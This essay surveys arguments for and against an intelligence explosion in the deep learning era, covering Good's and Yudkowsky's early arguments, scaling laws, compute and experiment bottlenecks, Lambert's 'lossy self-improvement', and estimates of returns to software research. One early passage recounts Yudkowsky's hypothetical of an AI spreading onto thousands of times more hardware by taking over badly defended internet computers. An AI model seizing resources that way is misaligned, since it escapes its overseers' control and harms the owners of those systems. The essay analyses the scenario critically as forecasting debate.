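# Objections to an intelligence explosion that the deep learning era strengthened

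## The original idea of an intelligence explosion and how AI is built today

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. The idea dates from the 1960s, long before anyone knew how to build a capable AI system. Since about 2012, the field has converged on one method, deep learning. Engineers set up a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a computer tunes them on large amounts of data until the network performs well. At the leading edge, this takes huge numbers of specialized chips, a lot of computing time and a great deal of money. These requirements gave skeptics of an intelligence explosion a stronger argument. If progress depends on machines, data and experiments, an AI system may be unable to produce a much better version of itself by reasoning alone.

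### Good's argument and the seed AI

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

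The argument depends on repetition, which Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes as the first AI designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. Good's premises support the first step. People built the first machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can probably improve on their design. But the premises don't establish how large the later gains are. If each gain is smaller than the last, the machines can keep improving and still only approach a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or an essential input runs short.

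Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), added a mechanism to Good's argument. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already included a section on "seed AI". The entry *Seed AI* on the forum LessWrong defines the term as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence and surpass the human level after many iterations. Yudkowsky also popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", by which he meant an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Ord has since applied the phrase even where humans still do almost all the work, while others reserve it for full automation.

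Yudkowsky's fullest short statement of the argument is a blog post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), which compares self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. A constant investment yields a constant return, so wealth grows linearly. If the returns are reinvested, wealth follows the equation dy/dt = m·y, where y is the amount held and m the rate of return, and grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements would compound its gains in the same way. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly or to run away ("go FOOM"), because gradual growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader objected in the comments that the equation doesn't require such precision, since m can take any value, and that without an estimate of m nobody can tell whether growth will be fast or slow. The objection was fair, and much of the later literature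 consists of attempts to estimate something like m.

Yudkowsky assumed that the scarce resource was insight. He expected the real break to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He thought hardware was plentiful, since computers had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned fast machines they did not know how to use for thinking. He asked readers to consider a successful AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. He never stated the third assumption, that tests are quick, but his timescale implies it, because an AI that redesigns itself too fast for humans to react cannot wait weeks to find out whether each redesign worked.

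None of this was unusual at the time. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the predominant view in the AI field was that software was the bottleneck, and that there might be "a glut of hardware" to run the right software on by the time it existed.

Yudkowsky did consider a scenario closer to what happened. The day after *Hard Takeoff* appeared, he described an AI that performs many tasks well but cannot handle AI theory. It depends on its researchers for progress, and it either already uses huge amounts of hardware or scales poorly. A hundred times more hardware would not be enough to make such an AI take off. He called this scenario less likely but could not rule it out, and he said that if it happened, it would count against him to some degree.

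### How a frontier model is made

Another reader of the 2008 post guessed that the working code of a true AI would be fairly small, and that the "mind" would consist mostly of a vast number of coefficients produced by learning. This describes today's most capable models well. The program that defines the network is short compared with the billions or trillions of weights, and no one writes the weights by hand. So an AI building a better successor can rewrite the program in an afternoon, but it then has to train the weights, which takes compute.

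Compute means computing work or capacity, and engineers measure the work in arithmetic operations. Developers use training compute to make a model, experimental compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run an existing model, whether for a customer or for a researcher who uses it as an assistant. The three often use the same chips, so a company that uses more compute for one has less for the others.

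Suppose a researcher has an idea for how the network could look back over a long text using less compute. Coming up with the idea takes human time. Increasingly, an AI model helps come up with it and write the code, which uses inference compute.

Next, the researcher trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, and compares them. These small experiments use modest amounts of compute, and many ideas fail at this stage. The rest go on to larger experiments, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one, or may make its training unstable. The team repeats the comparison at several model sizes and looks at the trend. The last and most expensive tests are near-frontier experiments, which are large enough relative to the biggest current models to show whether the idea works at full scale. All three stages use experimental compute, and by one estimate that Cunningham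 and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data. They gather web pages, books and program code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the mixture. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Part of this work is ordinary data processing, but using an existing model to grade, rewrite or generate text takes inference compute, and choosing between mixtures takes further experiments.

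Then the company commits to the long training run, usually called pretraining. The network reads the prepared text and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This repeats for weeks or months on a great many chips working together. In its plainest sense, training compute is the computation this run uses. Each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the adjustments have to happen in order, even with extra chips.

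After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practices on tasks and learns from the results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the version that matters most for mathematics and programming. The model writes out steps toward an answer that a program can check. If the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to write similar steps in future. This counts as training compute, although much of the work is generating attempts, which is the same operation as inference.

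Finally, the company evaluates the model and, if satisfied, deploys it. Testers run it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Both evaluation and deployment use inference compute. Deployment brings in the revenue that pays for the next model. The company's own researchers also use the new model in their work, which makes the modern process a loop of the kind Good had in mind. This loop is much longer than the seed AI's, and several of its stages consist mainly of waiting for machines to run.

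### Scaling laws

Companies risk so much on a single training run because the outcome is partly predictable. By training many models of different sizes, researchers have found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute, parameters and data grow. This pattern is called a scaling law. Researchers can fit the curve on small models and extend it to forecast the loss of a model far larger than any they have trained.

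Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law for language models in 2020. They found that loss followed a power law with a small exponent, so ten times the compute lowered it by only about 11%. Returns were dependable but steeply diminishing. Their fit also implied that a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model nearly 30 times bigger but train it on only three or four times as much text.

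In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the second part. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so each should grow with the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, the best choice is about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. Hoffmann's team checked the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and used about as much compute, but was trained on less than a quarter of the text.

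The square-root rule still gives a rough idea of how fast the need for data grows, which matters because the supply of human-written text is limited. It is less useful now as a recipe for training, because it minimizes the compute needed to reach a given training loss and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model takes less compute each time somebody uses it, so developers often train models well below the "optimal" size on far more text than the rule prescribes.

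A larger change came with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which Salvaggio credits with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025. The model generates much of its own training material by attempting tasks, and the developer has to supply the tasks and reliable ways to check the attempts. Models also began to reason at inference time, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. With the same weights, more inference compute produces better answers, at least up to a point. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 related pretraining to loss and covered neither effect. A model's ability now also depends on reinforcement learning and on how long it can reason before answering.

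### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers can improve a model by using more chips or better methods. To put the two on one scale, researchers measure how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less compute is needed. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Say a company trains a model this year with 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A year later, its researchers could reach the same performance with a third as many, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The company has also bought chips and can now run 4 × 10^25 operations. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12, and the new model should be about as good as one trained by last year's methods with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Without the new chips, effective compute would only have tripled.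 In a software-only intelligence explosion, the closest modern counterpart to the seed AI, algorithmic efficiency would grow faster and faster while the stock of hardware stayed fixed.

The tripling in the example is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year for the pretraining of small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model. The range is wide partly because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. The multiplication also relies on the assumption that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but some methods help only in large models.

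### Preventing, delaying and slowing

The claim that compute, data, or experiments "bottleneck" an intelligence explosion can mean that the constraint prevents the explosion, delays its start, or slows each step. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

The strongest claim is that a constraint prevents an intelligence explosion. If algorithmic efficiency stands at 1 and rises by 1 in a year, its growth rate is 100%. Suppose it later stands at 2, with the same people and the same chips. If it now rises by 1.5 a year, the growth rate has dropped to 75% and will keep dropping. If it rises by 2, growth stays at 100%. If it rises by 3, growth increases to 150%. Cunningham and colleagues call this third case self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a 1% gain in efficiency to raise the yearly improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs held fixed. A constraint prevents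 an explosion if it permanently keeps the response below that threshold. Efficiency can still improve in that case, but its growth rate doesn't rise.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle", as one of several possibilities. If the return on mental work grows only with the logarithm of that work, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms). Adding those 6 to the original million raises the yield only to 6.000003, so improvement nearly stops.

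Another kind of objection is that AI can reach the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but later than expected. AI may still be unable to do some part of the research job, or there may be too few chips to run enough artificial researchers. A ten-year delay matters a great deal to anyone making plans, but it doesn't indicate how fast progress will be once the missing piece arrives. Progress could even be faster after the delay if chips and data accumulate in the meantime.

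The last kind of objection concerns the length of each turn of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. If some stage takes a month however clever the AI is, at most twelve turns fit into a year, though each could still be a bigger jump than the one before. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and Ord shows that no process with a fixed generation time can do that, however large the jumps become. If the term has its ordinary meaning of progress that gets faster and faster, a month-long stage only limits the number of turns in a year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so the ordinary sense is more useful for most purposes.

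The same fact can support any of the three claims. A shortage of chips prevents an explosion if better methods cannot make up for missing hardware. It delays one if today's stock is too small but next year's will be enough, and it slows each step if experiments have to wait for chips. A constraint can also take effect only after the acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already reach half of the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed, however quickly it improves them.

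## The skeptical case: progress has to be bought with machines, experiments and time

In 2011 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the notes to his interview *Noam Brown*, points out that this was a year before AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success began the deep learning boom. A skeptic in 2011 could say that intelligence was complicated, or that research gets harder as a field matures, but it was much harder to name anything physical that a clever AI would lack. If AI was going to be a clever program, a small team might write it on ordinary computers and test each change by rerunning it.

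The most capable models today need some of the largest computers in the world. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, used this fact against Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that spreads onto thousands of times more hardware within minutes. Cannell expected the first human-level AI to need a supercomputer at least as large as the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A computer thousands of times larger probably doesn't exist, so the AI could neither rent one nor hack into one. An AI that began on a home computer would have plenty of room to grow, since by Cannell's estimate the largest supercomputers were a little under 10,000 times as powerful as his own home machine.

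Small teams also lost ground. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman (2023) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's remark that advances were coming from companies full of experts, and seldom from a "lone wolf". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained open language models, argues that AI depended more on research ideas before deep learning, whereas people now judge the best researchers by whether they can make their ideas work at scale in complex infrastructure. He expects coding agents to shift the balance partway back by making the engineering easier, but researchers will still need a cluster to test their ideas.

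### The chain of premises

The skeptics' argument combines points from several writers. AI has become more capable because developers have used more compute. Researchers have to test new ideas in large models, which takes compute and time. More compute costs money, and someone has to make the chips and build the data centers. So an AI that contributes only more thinking will see diminishing returns. Each step depends on an assumption that skeptics don't always state.

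In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert wrote that progress was "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-fulfilling feedback loop. The correlation alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because over the same years companies also hired more researchers, improved their data and found better methods. The argument counts against an explosion only if those better methods themselves depend on growing compute, so that companies would stop finding them if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

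Ideas need testing at scale only if small experiments mislead researchers often enough to matter. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run might well discard the idea. Davidson agrees that such methods count against a software-only explosion, though he thinks the effect is small. Newman mentions that superhuman researchers might get around the problem by learning to predict the result of a large run from small ones.

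Newman also illustrates why the need for experiments could hold back a large artificial workforce. He reasoned that if AI could do half the tasks in AI research, this would be loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and if it could do 90%, like having ten times as many. At 100%, the limit becomes the number of chips available to run artificial researchers. He roughly estimated that about 10,000 people would contribute to the first human-level AI, and that a leading company could then run the equivalent of a million. Research labor would grow a hundredfold without a matching increase in the compute for experiments, so many ideas would have to wait to be tested.

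He also cited an estimate that staff made up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model. Replacing them all with free labor would therefore release at most 18% of the money for more chips. This is a good argument against expecting savings on salaries to drive an explosion. It is less relevant to the hundredfold workforce, as Newman recognized, because cheap labor could make a larger difference by doing work that no company could previously afford.

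The objection came up again this autumn, after the research organization METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argued that engineers who work several times faster still need cluster time, power and clean data to test their ideas. Linch (2026) warns in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the feedback process has already begun, but grants that AI help doesn't directly supply more chips or data and that every experiment draws on the same limited compute. The disagreement is over how far better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, and the skeptical case depends on it being low.

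The need for more compute matters because new chips take a long time to arrive. Cannell put the lead time for new processors at months or years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats designing better chips and producing more chips as separate feedback loops, and predicts time lags in all of them. These delays would restrain a software-only explosion only if better software could not make up for the missing hardware.

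### How fast could an AI retrain itself?

Cannell tried to estimate the delay. He was arguing against a scenario he associated with Yudkowsky, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization in days or hours. He assumed that each step of self-improvement requires designing a better network or learning algorithm and then training a new model, so the compute needed for training sets a minimum time for each step.

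Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI processors, which together could do about 10^26 operations a day. He put the compute needed to train a human-level AI at between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, based mainly on how much processing a human brain does in its first 32 years. He then assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times as much compute. At the top of the range, the first level above human needs 10^27 operations, which would occupy all of those processors for ten days. At the bottom, the first level takes between two and three hours and the second takes a day. Cannell wrote that "perhaps 3 levels" might fit into a week in this case, but that is slightly too many, because the third level alone would take ten days.

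No AI would plausibly get all those chips. Cannell guessed that about a tenth of them were available to rent, and that renting the full stock would cost over a million dollars an hour. If training over the internet were also much less efficient than training in one place, each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer. He concluded that a fast takeoff was "possible but unlikely".

The calculation is a strong objection to an explosion within days, but a much weaker one to an explosion that takes a few years. A loop with steps of a hundred days could still accelerate if each new model brought a large enough gain. The stock of chips also grows, as Cannell noted. And an AI can get better results from existing weights, without a complete new training run, by reasoning for longer or using better tools.

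To rule out more than the fastest scenarios, Cannell also had to argue that a sudden and very large gain in software efficiency is unlikely. He claimed that today's designs are already near the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. In video games, one of his examples, programmers used to exploit each new generation of hardware within a few years, and no amount of cleverness will make a modern game engine run on an old Atari. He also argued that evolution had searched the space of possible brains for hundreds of millions of years and had repeatedly found similar solutions, which human researchers then rediscovered. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier that engineers have nearly reached, but that fall took seven years, so he may still be right about sudden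 leaps.

### When a feedback loop dies out

Even if every premise so far is true and additional thinking brings diminishing returns, an explosion could still happen, because returns can diminish and remain above the threshold for acceleration. The skeptic has to show that they fall below it, as in Newman's example of a manufacturer. A company spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to earn its money back. Research raises profits and profits pay for more research, but each dollar brings back too little to keep this feedback loop growing.

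Newman thought that AI might be in the same position. Early gains might look exponential and then level off, as smartphone sales did once most people had one. He expected progress to get harder just as AI reached the level of elite researchers, because by then AI would no longer learn much from human-written text, the easy improvements would be gone, and each change to a finely tuned system would take more work for a smaller effect. Similarly, *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes each new generation of agents as making the improvements within its reach and then hitting diminishing returns until a stronger model or better supporting software arrives. On this account, progress may continue in jumps, but running the same agents for longer isn't enough to produce the next one.

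Newman presented these as reasons to doubt a runaway loop. He could imagine progress doubling for several years, or AI help only keeping the existing pace going a bit longer. He thought rapid acceleration within months or years was conceivable with clearly superhuman researchers. He proposed watching whether capability was rising faster than research spending, and whether AI had moved from routine coding to designing training algorithms and new networks. He considered that shift necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient.

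### What is lost at each turn of the loop

Lambert made the most developed version of the skeptical case in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He defined recursive self-improvement as a loop that amplifies itself into an explosion, and he identified three assumptions behind it. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must run without losing efficiency. He accepted that models were becoming central to AI development, but he thought friction would undermine all three assumptions and leave what he called lossy self-improvement.

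Some of the loss arises because the research that AI can automate differs from the research that produces a better model. Agents are good at lowering a single number. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets them run experiments directly on processors to reduce a model's test loss. Lambert worries that a model with a lower test loss isn't always more useful to people, and that a model trained to score well on some tasks may not get better at designing its own successor. Much of the work after pretraining is gaining the last 1–3% of performance on one ability without damaging the others. He thinks the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together.

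His 2025 essay gives an example from building the open model Tülu 3. His team found that a small set of artificial data for teaching the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, an unplanned result he called "a lucky find". He contrasted this kind of work with Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo could far surpass humans because it had to deal with nothing outside the game and it was always clear who had won.

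More is lost when a company adds agents. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. The agents are also copies of similar models and tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert compares this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

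1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

When 90% of a project can run in parallel, ten agents make it about 5.3 times faster and a thousand agents about 9.9 times faster. No number of agents can make it more than 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. Lambert expects the part that can't run in parallel to consist of the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

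Amdahl's law sets a ceiling only while the serial part of the work stays the same. If an AI learns to choose the tasks and judge the results, that part shrinks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* allows for this by adding a term for how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. The limit may delay an explosion but need not rule it out. Lambert's stronger conclusion depends on his view that AI managers will soon face the same difficulty as human managers.

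The remaining loss occurs inside companies. Research leaders decide who gets chips and which projects to bet on, and Lambert doesn't expect them to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems working alone. He noted in 2025 that Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 processors to train its model Llama 3, and argued that if a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies would give customers much less compute. His view of how much this matters has changed. In March 2026 he wrote that it wasn't a substantial obstacle and would have only a very minor effect on the rate of improvement. By September he considered company politics and scarce resources "a major factor" (*Where I stand on RSI*, 2026).

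Lambert combines these losses with the complexity brake, an idea he takes from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Scaling laws have a similar effect, since each further step in performance takes several times as much compute as the last. If AI makes researchers exponentially more productive while the compute needed for each step also grows exponentially, the two can roughly cancel out. Lambert therefore expects real gains and a trend that looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. His prediction is weakened by not specifying a measure, because on many benchmark scales a straight line already corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

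### How well has Lambert's argument held up?

Lambert's 2025 essay was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI doubles the speed of AI progress and eventually multiplies it by 100. A reader who thought a software-only explosion likely replied in the comments that the scenario credited superhuman programmers with only about a fivefold acceleration. His own estimate was threefold. The larger factors came later, from AI that could beat people at every part of AI research, including the messy work with data. The scenario allowed about five years of unassisted human effort to get from superhuman programmers to that more capable AI. If that reply is right, the difficulty of automating research taste delays an explosion but has little effect on it once it starts.

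Parts of Lambert's essay are now out of date. Lambert took AI's lack of scientific discoveries as a sign that better coding wouldn't lead to original research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Lambert also predicted that AI progress would show no obvious acceleration. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years, and that AI assistance caused most of the speedup. A single doubling of the pace is still compatible with Newman's forecast, and with a feedback loop that weakens later.

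In 2025 Lambert thought AI would struggle with data research, but by October 2026 he found it reasonable to expect AI to automate the choice of data and network designs for current kinds of models within two or three years. He now expects experiments to run ten times faster. He still doubts that AI will get much better at forming hypotheses and building intuition, or that it will find the next big change of method. He would reconsider if AI made a fundamental breakthrough of that kind. His objection is now narrower, and it rests less on the need for machines and more on a limit to AI's originality.

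### Which objections would prevent an explosion?

Even if true, most of these objections rule out an intelligence explosion only when combined with a further assumption, usually that nothing can replace the scarce input.

| Feature of deep learning | Objection it supports | Prevents, delays or slows? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability has grown along with compute | Better methods will dry up if the stock of chips stops growing | Prevents a software-only explosion if better methods depend on new chips |
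| Some methods pay off only in large models | Researchers with small test budgets will miss them | Slows the search; prevents a software-only explosion if most large gains are of this kind |
| Researchers test ideas by training models | Artificial researchers will have to wait for compute | Slows each step; prevents an explosion if thinking cannot replace experiments |
| A new model needs a long training run | An AI cannot rewrite itself in minutes | Slows each step |
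| Models learn from huge amounts of data | Human-written text will run short | Delays an explosion until developers find a substitute; prevents it if there is none |
| Chips and data centers take months or years to build | Hardware cannot keep up with artificial researchers | Delays the start, and slows any loop that needs new hardware |
| Each generation of models costs more | Companies will run out of money or ration research compute | Delays or slows; prevents an explosion if revenue permanently falls short |
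| Good research balances many goals that are hard to measure | AI will automate only the narrow parts | Delays an explosion until AI can do the rest; prevents it if people always remain the bottleneck |
| Agents are copies of similar models | Adding more of them brings repetition | Slows each step, and may delay the start |

Long training runs are the clearest case of a constraint that only slows the process. But the dependence of better methods on growing compute could stop a software-only loop altogether.

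### Fast progress without a fast takeoff

Few of these writers expect AI to stop improving. Lambert thinks the cost of a given level of model ability will fall nearly exponentially in the coming years, possibly faster than it has so far, and he wrote in March that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI forecasts, gives little weight to AI agents' current weaknesses in research because companies may soon overcome them. He objects that people too readily equate delegating tasks with automating a whole process, and automating a process with speeding up progress. Even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, he expects people to remain essential for the hard-to-define work in between. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by the futurist Ramez Naam, questions how strong the loop is.

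The two camps can be surprisingly close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines. Kokotajlo gives over a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

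## The opposing case: better software would be enough

Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that new chips take a long time to arrive, but they think AI progress could accelerate on the chips companies already have. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research, and they hold the stock of hardware fixed from then on. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so the argument is harder to make under this assumption. Eth and Davidson define software as everything except hardware, including network designs, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work as an agent.

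### How better software produces more researchers

Running a model takes much less compute than training it. Eth and Davidson estimated that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected millions within a few years. They also co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), along with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The paper's estimate is therefore higher, at about 20 million researchers, though it could be off by up to a factor of ten either way.

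This assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more compute to run than today's models, and the first ones may need far more. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only the work of a few thousand people. But whenever someone halves the compute each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Those researchers then look for the next improvement, which is the feedback loop Eth and Davidson describe.

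More efficient training also contributes to the loop, because a company can train a more capable model with the same compute. To measure both effects on one scale, Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when AI's total research output rises as much as it would if the number of copies doubled.

Fully automating AI research would speed it up even without a lasting feedback loop. Eth and Davidson thought the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the larger workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. An explosion would then require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

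### Why the threshold is 1

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Later ideas are harder to find, so the next doubling will take more papers. If it takes four, the two researchers need another two months. If it takes six, they need three months, and if it takes three, six weeks. The loop speeds up when each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

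The returns to software research, r, express this as a single number. r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r stays constant, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1 the factor is 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and at r = 1.4 it takes about 18% less time. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

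| Doubling of software | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 25 days |
| Third | 55 days | 20 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 17 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 14 days |
| All five | 300 days | 106 days |

With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet software still improves 32-fold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match how much AI was improving each year from all sources, including hardware and spending. So even a feedback loop that slows down could bring a year of rapid change, when AI can already do all AI research.

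With r = 1.4, software improves a thousandfold in about 146 days, and the formula gives infinity after about 169 days. In reality, r would fall as software approached physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by adding a parameter p, where doubling research labor multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The factor in the table then becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their median for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%. With r = 1.4, each doubling then takes 94% as long as the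 last, compared with 82% in the table. A low p makes the acceleration at any given r much more gradual, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of software efficiency. Many of the figures in this debate come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They used a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

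(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. Research effort is I, and θ is a constant. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as software improves, and a larger λ means that adding research effort at a given time speeds up software progress more. The ratio λ/β is r.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
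|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Ratings of the program Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Number of published authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Number of published authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Number of published authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
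| Linear programming, a type of optimization | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Number of published authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of progress, and is the only field with a central estimate below 1, though its range includes 1. The chess figure also measures the return on running more tests, so it doesn't show how much progress additional thinking would produce if the number of tests stayed the same. A rough method can easily mislead here. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, about three times the more careful estimate.

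For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress. Combining it with broad starting assumptions about β and λ narrowed the possible values of r but couldn't test whether the equation was right. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because it leaves out the growing amount of compute they used and treats a student's first paper like the work of a leading laboratory.

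Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only the estimate for language models, 1.9, has a 90% range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

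That timetable depends heavily on p. Their calculation uses a value of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3, and the same r and starting point, a tenfold acceleration would take about six years. An estimate of r above 1 therefore supports the claim that progress would accelerate, but is little help in judging whether this would take months or years.

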